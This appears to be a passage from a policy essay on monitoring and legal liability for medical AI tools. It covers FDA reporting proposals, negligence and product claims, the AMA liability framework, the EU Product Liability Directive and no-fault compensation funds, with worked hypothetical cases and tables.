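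Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send the FDA quarterly updates as well as individual reports. A manufacturer would have to declare significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. It would also check how the device performs in different groups of patients, and whether similar patients get similar results. A skin cancer program might fail the last check if it reacted to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and therefore raised more false alarms in paler people.

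Quarterly updates would catch problems that no clinician can report. But the manufacturer needs data from hospitals to write them, and Babic and colleagues concede that the patients a device is used on can change without the manufacturer knowing. An update based on old test data would formally satisfy the duty but give the regulator very little information.

### The device industry's objections

Device makers argue that they already do most of this. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, and RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* collects the industry's replies. AdvaMed, the largest of the trade groups, opposed "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and pointed to the quality management systems that the law already requires. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association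 said these systems include collecting feedback, handling complaints and dealing with faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

There is a good case against duplicate reporting. A manufacturer with the device's logs can find out much more about a fault than a regulator can from a report with no date or location, and staff who fill in a second set of forms have less time to investigate. Devices also vary widely in risk. AdvaMed told the FDA there was "no one-size-fits all approach", as MedTech Dive reported, and said that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could undermine safety and innovation. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, suggested compulsory studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for low-risk ones.

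However, a quality system is internal to the company, and a complaint procedure starts only when someone complains. It won't detect doctors who ignore a useless tool, and one hospital won't learn from it about another's near miss. Companies don't always run these systems well, either. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the agency's new quality rules, although that finding concerns device makers in general, not AI companies specifically.

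Some of the industry's customers also disagree with it. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to record not only deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but also whether an algorithm gives stable results and whether the patients it is used on still resemble those in its training data. RAPS reported that the American College of Radiology had earlier urged the agency to update its procedures for generative AI, while AdvaMed considered the existing powers sufficient. Radiologists have more experience with AI devices than most doctors, since about three quarters of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were for radiology.

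### The FDA's 2026 consultation

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) linked the paper both to patient safety and to the Trump administration's aim of bringing AI medical products to market faster. The paper contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments.

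Much of the debate is about a trade-off that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat standard tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of the output, or watch for a decline in performance. These checks could find errors that nobody had reported.

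If the FDA accepts weaker evidence at the start, patients will be relying on monitoring that may not work. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of devices that had one. The gap was smaller and quite uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. The FDA still has reason to be cautious, particularly when so many recalled devices had no matching report.

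Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber accepts that the framework could err "in either direction", so it is not arguing against all new duties.

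The FDA has also asked who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want the agency to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Hospital Association made a similar argument in 2025, adding that many rural hospitals lack the staff for continuous measurement. Developers do know more about the model, but a duty on them alone would leave them guessing about patient outcomes unless hospitals also had to share what they know, in a form that even a small hospital could manage.

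Many generative devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. If that company updates its model, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device and asks whether contracts or technical controls could alert the manufacturer to such updates. Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models, but this would be voluntary under the agency's current idea. A manufacturer with no right to advance notice might learn about an update from the errors it caused.

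None of this is binding yet, and Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance took several more years. The FDA has also left open whether it already has the legal authority for these ideas, so some of them may need an act of Congress. In the meantime, the 1995 regulation would govern reports on any generative device the FDA authorises.

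## Who should pay under negligence and product liability

A regulator may order a developer to correct a faulty AI tool, but this does not compensate patients the tool has already harmed. To get money, an injured patient usually has to bring a claim, and with AI there may be several possible defendants. Some people think the clinician should pay because she made the final decision. Others think the developer or the hospital should pay because they controlled the risk. A compromise is to divide the damages according to how much control each of them had.

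Suppose nobody in the emergency department asks the woman with the penicillin allergy about allergies, she takes the amoxicillin, and lack of oxygen leaves her with brain damage. She could sue the family doctor who signed the note, the emergency doctor who prescribed the drug, the clinic, the hospital and the developer of the drafting tool. The developer of the emergency department's program has a better defence than the others because its software worked correctly with the record it had.

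### What the patient has to prove

Her claim against either doctor would be for negligence. She must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and so caused her injury. The duty is easy to show, because she was their patient. To show that a doctor fell below the standard, she usually needs another doctor to testify about what a reasonable colleague would have done. An emergency doctor who prescribes a penicillin without asking about allergies has a weak defense. The family doctor's liability is less clear, because courts have rarely had to decide how closely a reasonable doctor reads a drafted note.

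That standard is also changing. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says AI may change what counts as reasonable practice. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that a prudent psychiatrist's job already includes overseeing the AI in her workflow.

A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American doctors work in hospitals that don't employ them. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it bought a tool without testing it, ignored complaints about it or left staff no time to check its output. To prove this, the patient needs the hospital's internal records, and US law may protect some of its safety reviews from disclosure.

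She could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing fault in a single unit, a bad design and an inadequate warning. Every clinic runs the same drafting tool, so she would probably challenge the design or the warning. She might first have to persuade the court that software is a product, a question American courts have not settled.

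It is hard to prove that a model was badly designed when nobody can see how it works. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote a 2025 report on medical AI, says in Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about the system's inner workings, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. An engineer can identify the weak rung in a broken ladder and describe a stronger one, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that dropped the allergy, and retraining the model to fix the error might introduce others.

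She may still be able to prove a defect without examining the model's inner workings. In a hypothetical test, her expert plays 1,000 recorded consultations through the tool. A patient mentions a drug allergy in each one, and the tool leaves out 30 of the allergies. The expert then adds a simple program that searches each transcript for drug names near words such as "allergic" and shows the doctor what the note omits, which reduces the number of missed allergies to five. The tool with this program added is a reasonable, inexpensive alternative design. But she needs to test the version of the tool that produced her note, and the developer may have replaced it. If the clinic has deleted the recording of her appointment, she may not even be able to prove that she mentioned penicillin.

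Causation is fairly simple to prove in her case, because the emergency department's program would have warned against amoxicillin if the allergy had been on record. Causation would be harder to prove for a patient whose sepsis the AI rated as low risk, since the hospital could argue that he would have gone into shock anyway.

The developer has further defences. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, which many US courts apply, a maker of drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. A developer that told doctors to check every draft will rely on this rule. The warning would not necessarily excuse a flaw that the developer could have removed from the design at little cost. Makers of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review have a stronger defence, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law blocks most state claims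 about such devices. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route and don't get the same protection.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who worked on the same 2025 report as Cohen, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve these questions. She may well be right, but many claims will never reach court. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, and a case that needs experts in both medicine and software is expensive to bring. A patient with a modest injury may therefore not find a lawyer.

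### The case for holding the clinician liable

Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that healthcare providers in most US states are liable when something goes wrong with a patient, whether or not they used AI. There is a good argument for keeping this rule, because the clinician is the only person in the chain who has met the patient. She can ask about allergies, notice that the patient looks worse than the score suggests, and decline to follow the software. She also has a reason to check the software's advice if she can lose a lawsuit for accepting bad advice.

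Clinician liability also suits patients in some ways. A patient knows who treated her but may not know which companies' software shaped the treatment. Malpractice law is well established, and doctors generally carry insurance. A patient who has to sue a software company faces a defendant with more lawyers and must rely on a legal theory that few courts have tested.

Some doctors accept this responsibility, with conditions. One speaker at an AMA event said physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The speaker also wanted the law to make developers disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do. Doctors can hardly choose when to trust a tool without that information.

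The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always push doctors towards better care. The law protects a doctor who follows the standard of care. The legally safest way for her to use AI is therefore to confirm what she would have done anyway, according to a JAMA article by the legal scholar Nicholson Price and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Suppose the AI recommends a higher dose than usual. If she follows it and the patient is harmed, she may be liable because she departed from standard practice. If she gives the usual dose, she is probably safe from liability, even if the patient would have done better on the higher one. Patients then lose the benefit of the AI when its advice is better than the doctor's own judgement.

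This incentive will weaken if following AI becomes standard practice, but doctors may be no safer, because they could then be sued for following the software or for ignoring it. In a 2024 brief on state policy, the AMA already asked what liability physicians might face for not using AI. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls it a "no-win" scenario when doctors must answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

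### Clinicians as liability sinks

In 2024 Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues argued that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", which draw legal responsibility away from the AI and the companies behind it, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. On this view, the law treats the clinician as the one who made the decision, even though the AI shaped it. She can't inspect the model and may have no say in whether the hospital uses it. The patient sues her because a malpractice claim is simpler than a claim about software. She then bears the cost of an error in a tool she can't fix, and the developer, who can fix it, has less reason to do so.

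According to Bettelheim, legal and medical experts warn that an AI triage system may misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA adds that a system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor may have no way to check what data it used. In both cases, the doctor makes the final decision but has little chance of making a better one.

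Regulators can add to physicians' legal duties. According to the AMA, a final US government rule on discrimination in healthcare requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed that part of the rule when it was proposed in 2022. An individual doctor would find the requirement very hard to meet, because algorithmic bias seldom shows in her own cases.

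One weakness of the liability-sink argument is that negligence law holds doctors liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. If no reasonable doctor could have known that the laboratory results were incomplete, the doctor wasn't negligent and should win. The patient may also be unable to prove a defect in the software, in which case she gets nothing and bears the loss instead of the doctor.

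The argument works better for errors that a doctor could catch in theory but often won't in practice. The family doctor signed a note that left out the allergy, and a careful reader who remembered the appointment would have noticed the omission. A jury is likely to think the doctor should have read the note properly. If the doctor had 40 such notes to sign that day, the clinic's schedule and the tool's design contributed as much as the doctor's carelessness did. Whether this liability is fair therefore depends heavily on how often clinicians miss errors under such conditions.

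Clinicians also rarely pay damages themselves, since an insurer or employer usually does. That answers part of the complaint, but the doctor may still face years of litigation and higher premiums. US insurers must also report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals consult before hiring, so a settlement the doctor makes over a software error goes on the doctor's record but not the developer's.

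She could in principle recover some of the money from the developer by arguing that its tool was partly to blame. But her insurer would have to prove much of what the patient found too hard to prove, and a contract may block the claim.

### The case for making developers or hospitals pay

Economists who study accidents usually want the cost to fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, and for a repeated software error that is often the developer. If the drafting tool omits 3% of allergies, the developer can correct the error once, for every patient, by adding a check. Otherwise, thousands of doctors each have to try to catch the omissions several times a day. The developer can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers through the price, so a tool that causes many injuries would cost more than a safer competitor.

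The hospital chooses the tool, decides which patients to use it on, sets the staffing and may require staff to use it. A doctor who would have preferred to work without the tool has a strong argument that the hospital should answer for the tool's errors.

The AMA took this position on mandates years ago. Its earlier policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, held that whoever requires the use of AI must bear all applicable liability, and that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. The case for developer liability is strongest for autonomous systems, because no clinician makes the final decision. If Utah's acne app issues a prescription before any doctor has seen it, it is hard to see what a doctor could have done about it.

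Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told TechNation that putting all the liability on the end user seemed misguided. Putting none on the end user would also cause problems, because a doctor who can't be sued for accepting a dangerous recommendation has less reason to read it carefully. Developers can't see the patient, and they sell tools that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes. If a developer had to pay for every missed tumour, including those that any radiologist would have missed, it might withdraw a tool that finds more tumours than radiologists do alone.

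A hospital that had to pay for all AI errors might avoid useful tools. Large health systems can test software and negotiate with vendors, but a rural hospital with two IT staff can do little of either. If liability depended only on who deployed the tool, the rural hospital would carry the same risk as a large one but have much less control over it.

### Dividing the bill according to control

These difficulties are the best argument for sharing liability. A court could hold the developer liable for an unsafe design, the hospital for poor testing or staffing, and the clinician for ignoring something she had the time and information to notice. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.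 He added that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that use it. The framework builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should govern AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Each group has distinct responsibilities for preventing harm (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Because much of the development and deployment of AI is outside physicians' control, the association thinks the job of protecting patients from it should not fall to them. It wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm, according to Tanner.

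Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticises indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can undo a careful division of responsibility, because a hospital or practice that signs one may agree to pay the developer's share as well as its own.

In the second week of November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that in those cases the AMA wants the claim to go to the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly to a health system that required the tool, instead of becoming a malpractice claim against the physician. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a specific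 product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

In 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA) said it would seek limits on physicians' liability for AI. It later told the White House that liability worries make doctors hesitate to adopt the technology, and asked for a system that apportions liability appropriately and limits what physicians owe for AI errors (AMA). The AMA represents physicians and is arguing for its members to pay less. The argument may still be right, but hospitals and developers would each have a different view of who controls what.

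The new law's protection depends on how courts read the phrase "as intended". The drafting tool's developer intends the doctor to read each note before signing it, so a family doctor who signs without reading has arguably not used the tool as intended and would lose the protection. If courts agree, the law would protect careful doctors, who were already unlikely to lose a negligence case, and do little for the rushed doctors in the liability-sink argument. If courts read the phrase loosely, a doctor could sign anything the software produced and remain immune.

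Patients could also be worse off if a legislature protected doctors without making it easier to sue developers. The injured woman would lose her easiest defendant and still have to prove a defect in a model she can't examine. The disclosure the AMA demands would help her somewhat, because a published error rate for missed allergies, for example, would be useful evidence. It would help her more if the same law gave her access to the tool's logs and to the version that wrote her note.

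### How licence terms and indemnity clauses move the cost

Vendors of clinical software often write into their licences that the clinician remains responsible for every medical decision. A KevinMD commentary objects to terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence to practise. It argues that "Assume nothing, disclaim everything" worked when software just scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It recommends that vendors offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification, and that investors ask how a company divides liability between itself and the prescribing clinician.

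A licence can protect the developer in several ways. It may state that the software only supports decisions and that the doctor makes them. It may also cap what the developer owes the hospital, perhaps at a year's fees. An indemnity clause can require the hospital to repay the developer if a patient successfully sues the developer. It can also require the developer to cover the hospital.

In a hypothetical case, a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the hospital 30% and the doctor 10%.

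| Arrangement | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Doctor pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity clause | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Hospital indemnifies developer | $0 | $1.8 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Developer indemnifies hospital | $1.8 million | $0 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Developer is bankrupt and uninsured | $0 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

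The jury reached the same verdict each time. In the second row, the developer has no financial reason to improve its product, even though the jury found it mostly to blame. In the first three rows, it makes no difference to the patient who pays, and she and the doctor may never learn about the clause. Some courts refuse to enforce a promise to pay for another party's carelessness, particularly if the wording is vague.

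The last row assumes a state where each defendant owes only its own share. The patient loses $1.2 million because the company most at fault has no money. In a state where she can collect the whole award from any defendant, the hospital would have to pay the missing share. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would prevent both outcomes if it covered enough.

Cohen warns that such contracts make lawsuits harder in another way. The parties may blame one another, and may already have agreed to reallocate the liability or be suing each other over it. A patient can wait a year while the hospital and the vendor argue over a contract she has never seen.

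### The Alabama heart-screening case

A 2023 Alabama Supreme Court case, SC-2022-0847, concerned a wrongful-death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim writes that the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

This explanation warrants some caution because a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, and patients don't sign the licence between a clinic and its software vendor. If the licence alone had defeated the family's claim, any developer could avoid liability to patients by adding a sentence to its terms.

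A licence can have a more limited use as evidence of who had agreed to do what. To win in negligence, the family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. An agreement that reserves medical judgement for doctors supports the developer's argument that it supplied a tool and did not practise medicine. The same agreement would be much less convincing in another patient's case if the developer had trained the clinic's staff, set the threshold for an abnormal result or advertised the tool as more reliable than a doctor.

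The case is weak support for a general rule that disclaimers work, because it comes from one state and Bettelheim's short account doesn't show which of these roles the licence played. It would also be of little help in deciding cases about autonomous systems, because a licence can't truthfully leave the final decision to a doctor if no doctor makes one.

The rule on superseding causes in California's vetoed AB 2575 would not have stopped a developer from arguing that it owed the patient no duty.

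### The dispute over agents

Agents make the usual licence terms harder to defend. When a doctor prescribes a drug that a hospital's software recommended, the doctor has at least made an identifiable decision. An agent might retrieve a record, order a test, message the patient and update the chart before anyone checks its actions. Anderson told Tanner that there is "a standoff right now" between many health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them.

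"Right now it's the health system" that is responsible when things go wrong, Anderson said. He said the health systems he talks to are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk work. Hospitals are especially worried that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' private information, and the clinician may not know until a patient complains.

The hospital can reasonably argue that the laboratory should pay, because the laboratory trained the model and knows most about how it behaves. The laboratory can reasonably reply that the hospital decides which records the agent can open and which actions it can take without approval. If the laboratory accepted liability for everything the agent did, it would want a say in those permissions, while a hospital that accepted liability would want to inspect the model and hear about updates in advance. Neither is likely to get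 all it wants, which may be why they argue about control as much as money. A contract could at least tie liability to control, so that the laboratory pays if the agent ignores a restriction and the hospital pays if it never set one.

### Insuring the AI

Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson thinks this may signal that technology companies are starting to accept a share of the liability, especially for semi-autonomous uses. He also says Utah is considering shared liability. The state already requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance or set aside funds, so Doctronic's policy doesn't show that companies would buy such cover voluntarily.

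Insurance makes a patient who wins a claim more likely to be paid. It could also make the AI safer, since an insurer that expects to pay for errors may ask for test results, require physicians to review risky cases, or charge more after a year with many claims. Insurers need data on how often the systems cause harm to do this well, but very little exists. For now, they may have to guess at the premium or exclude the riskiest uses.

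Malpractice insurance developed around doctors, who usually harm patients one at a time, but software can harm many at once. Suppose an AI company has $10 million of cover, and a faulty update injures 500 patients before anyone notices. The policy would pay an average of $20,000 each, which might not cover one hospital stay. A law requiring "adequate" insurance, as the AMA wants, would have to set the amount with such an event in mind.

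An insurance policy also does not change what the patient has to prove. If the company denies that its AI was at fault, its insurer will pay for its defence. Removing the dispute over fault would require a different scheme, such as a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, changes the rules of proof and replaces a law from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products marketed or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so for some years two patients injured by similar tools could have different rights.

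The directive defines software, including AI and cloud software, as a product. Lawyers had argued for decades about whether the 1985 law covered software. As under the old law, a patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a system is defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after release.

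Developers also remain responsible for software they still control after the sale. If an update makes a sepsis model less accurate, or the developer fails to supply a necessary safety update, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the original version was sound. If a drafting tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and that model was the defective component, the patient may be able to claim against that company too. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

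The rules on evidence address the problem of opaque models. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

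A further presumption applies when scientific or technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the patient to prove her case, even after disclosure. She then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court presumes that defect or link, and the developer can try to prove otherwise. The woman with the allergy would not have to explain why the model dropped her remark about penicillin. She might succeed by showing that she made the remark, that the note omitted it and that the tool often omits such remarks.

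Under these rules, a developer can't use a licence or any other contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. It also can't reduce what it owes that person because someone else, such as the doctor who didn't read the note, contributed to the harm, though it can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. These rules go further than AB 2575, which would have let a jury assign part of the fault to the doctor.

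Developers keep some important defences. They can argue that a warning to check every draft reduced the safety people were entitled to expect. In many member states they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer of a new kind of model might well try this defence, although ordinary testing would find an error such as a missing allergy.

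The directive doesn't help a patient whose complaint is about the hospital. If the clinic gave its doctors no time to read their notes, or the hospital ignored months of complaints about a tool, she needs a negligence claim under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims over AI by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient may therefore find it easier to win against the company that made the tool than against the hospital that told its staff to use it.

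## The case for compensation without proof of fault

An injured patient still has to bring a claim against someone under both the American Medical Association's framework, which changes who should pay her, and the EU's Product Liability Directive, which changes what she has to prove. Supporters of no-fault compensation argue that when a model, a clinician and a hospital together cause an injury, proving who was at fault can cost more than the claim is worth. They want a fund or insurer to pay the patient first, with any dispute over blame handled without her.

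Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argued for compensation without proof of fault when AI advises clinicians. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department that has told her to use a chest-pain program. She believes the program is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of one condition and she treats the patient for it, but he has another condition that makes the treatment very risky. Under the usual legal standard, she is negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly. But she had little time to question a program that her employer had told her to use.

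Holm and colleagues think most doctors in her position are not negligent, and that patients will find it hard to prove otherwise. If doctors follow highly accurate AI, they should harm fewer patients, but each patient they do harm therefore has less chance of winning a claim.

Suing the developer may not help either, because one error doesn't make a product defective. Suppose two programs each find 97% of patients with a certain cancer but miss different patients. Any patient missed by one program can show that the other would have found the cancer, but neither program is worse than the other. Holm and colleagues would replace these disputes by asking whether the outcome was unexpected and whether it was harmful.

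Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, argues that courts exist to let people hold wrongdoers to account. If nobody breached a duty to the patient, nobody wronged her, so judges shouldn't stretch the law to find that someone did, and a fund should compensate her instead. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for regulatory sandboxes, where governments relax some rules so that companies can test new products. A state that designs and supervises such a trial helps create the risk, so it owes compensation to the people the trial injures. Utah's prescribing pilots are trials of this kind, but Utah relies on lawsuits and the companies' own insurance or funds to compensate patients.

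In its guidance on large generative models, the World Health Organization (WHO) accepts that some harm is inevitable and calls in general terms for mechanisms to compensate patients, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. WHO also wants countries to clarify who is responsible when AI causes harm, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare* (2025). A government could set up compensation without clarifying responsibility, since a fund can pay a patient while responsibility is still in dispute.

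### How existing schemes work

Several countries already compensate medical injuries without proof of fault, and the United States does so for vaccine injuries. The figures in this table come from ACC (2025), New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs its scheme; Löf (2026), the Swedish regions' mutual insurer; mctlaw (2026), a law firm that represents vaccine claimants; and Pacian and Piekut (2026), in *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*.

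| Scheme | Who pays | What the patient must show | Claims and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, treatment injury | Earners through a levy, and taxpayers | Treatment caused an injury that was not an ordinary consequence of it | ACC accepted 17,768 of 23,838 claims in 2024/25 and paid NZ$412 million on new and old claims |
| Sweden, patient insurance | The regions' mutual insurer | The injury was avoidable | Just over 40% of claims decided in 2025 succeeded; Löf paid just under SEK 740 million |
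| US, vaccine injury | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax on each dose | A listed injury, or one that the vaccine probably caused | 12,588 successful claims and about $5.5 billion over four decades |
| Poland, medical events | A state-run fund | Better care would very probably have avoided the injury | 586 awards from about 1,314 decisions in 2025, worth PLN 34 million |

New Zealand's scheme is the broadest. Since 1974 it has covered almost all kinds of personal injury, and in return it bars most lawsuits over them, as *A no-fault approach to medical error* explains. ACC's *Understanding treatment injury cover* defines treatment to include diagnosis, failure to treat in time, equipment failure and the support systems behind care, so many injuries involving clinical AI could probably qualify. The patient must still show that treatment caused the injury. Holm and colleagues say this only means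 showing that the injury was not a usual consequence of care, but ACC requires a clear causal link, and AustLII's *Treatment injury* says treatment must more likely than not have caused the injury.

ACC also excludes injuries that result solely from how a health service allocated its resources. If a patient was injured at a hospital that had too few radiologists to check its AI's work, ACC might have to decide whether the shortage was the only cause.

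ACC takes an average of 39 days to decide complicated claims, which include those for treatment injuries, according to its *Injury claim statistics*. Claims are less likely to succeed when the complaint is that somebody failed to act. RNZ's *ACC paid out $92m to people who didn't receive medical treatment* (2025) reported that ACC had accepted 1,103 such claims and rejected 1,268 in roughly five years, a success rate of 47%, compared with 75% for all treatment injuries in the latest year. A sepsis alert that never fires or a scan that a program wrongly clears would lead to this kind of claim. The successful claims included 444 for a late or missed diagnosis, which received an average of about NZ$104,000.

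Sweden has had patient insurance since 1975. The Swedish insurer Löf pays only for avoidable injuries, and patients have ten years from the injury to report it. An investigator must compare the patient's care with better care, but doesn't have to name a careless person. In Denmark, private hospitals and clinics must buy their own cover for patient injuries. *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026), from the Danish patient compensation body Patienterstatningen, reports 751 decisions under this cover in 2025, 29.4% of them in the patient's favour.

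The US vaccine programme lists injuries for each vaccine and presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appeared within a set time. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury, but a plausible theory from a credible expert may be enough, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. The average award is about $437,000. The programme adapts slowly. As of June 2026 it still didn't cover COVID-19 vaccines, because the health secretary had not added them to the list and Congress had not authorised a tax on them, according to mctlaw. A similar list for AI would have to keep up with software that changes every few months.

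Poland's fund is the newest and covers publicly funded hospital care. A patient can receive between PLN 2,000 and PLN 200,000 for an injury, and a relative of a patient who died can receive PLN 20,000 to PLN 100,000. Patients have 30 days to accept or decline an offer. Those who accept give up any other claim over the harm that was apparent when they applied. Applications rose from 111 in the last months of 2023 to more than 2,500 in 2025, and the average award in 2025 was about PLN 58,000.

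### One missed tumour under three rules

In an invented case, a 50-year-old man has a chest X-ray, and the hospital's AI marks it as normal. A radiologist with a long queue agrees after a few seconds. Nobody else reads the X-ray because the hospital stopped second readings when it bought the AI. A year later, a doctor finds lung cancer. The man needs harsher treatment than he would have a year earlier, and the extra treatment and lost earnings cost him $200,000.

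We assume a lawyer takes 30% of any award and pays for experts in advance, recovering that money only if the case succeeds. Experts cost $40,000 for a negligence claim and $100,000 for a product claim, which requires testing the software. The fund pays 60% of proven losses, up to $300,000, and accepts half of claims like his, close to ACC's acceptance rate for care that was delayed or never given.

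| | Negligence | Product liability | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he must prove | The radiologist or hospital was careless, and this caused the extra harm | The program was defective, and the defect caused the extra harm | Good care would have found the tumour and avoided the extra harm |
| Time to a decision | 4 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Chance of success | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| What he keeps if he succeeds | $100,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
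| Average over many such claims | $40,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Who bears the cost | The hospital's or radiologist's insurer | The developer or its insurer | Everyone who pays into the fund |

The averages for the two lawsuits are too optimistic, because the man probably won't find a lawyer, and without one he gets nothing from either. In the negligence claim, the lawyer would spend $40,000 for a 40% chance of getting back $100,000 in fees and expert costs. On average, the lawyer would only break even and earn nothing for years of work. In the product claim, the lawyer would lose $52,000 on average.

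The fund doesn't free him from proving causation. If the cancer was already incurable when he had the X-ray, all three claims could fail.

A patient with a very serious injury might prefer to sue. If the man had lost $2 million, a successful negligence claim would leave him with $1.36 million, while the fund would pay only $300,000. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points out that some US states with no-fault car insurance deal with this by letting people sue over severe injuries. An AI fund could do the same, though the companies that pay for it would have to insure against lawsuits as well.

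### What counts as an AI injury

A fund for AI injuries alone has to separate them from other injuries. Covering everyone whose care involved AI would be simple, but if clinics use AI to draft nearly every note, the fund would cover nearly every patient. The fund could instead require proof that a wrong output contributed to the harm, but this would bring back some of the arguments about causes that it is supposed to avoid. Haykel favours set categories of harm with a payment schedule for each. One category might be an allergic reaction after an AI tool left a known allergy out of the record.

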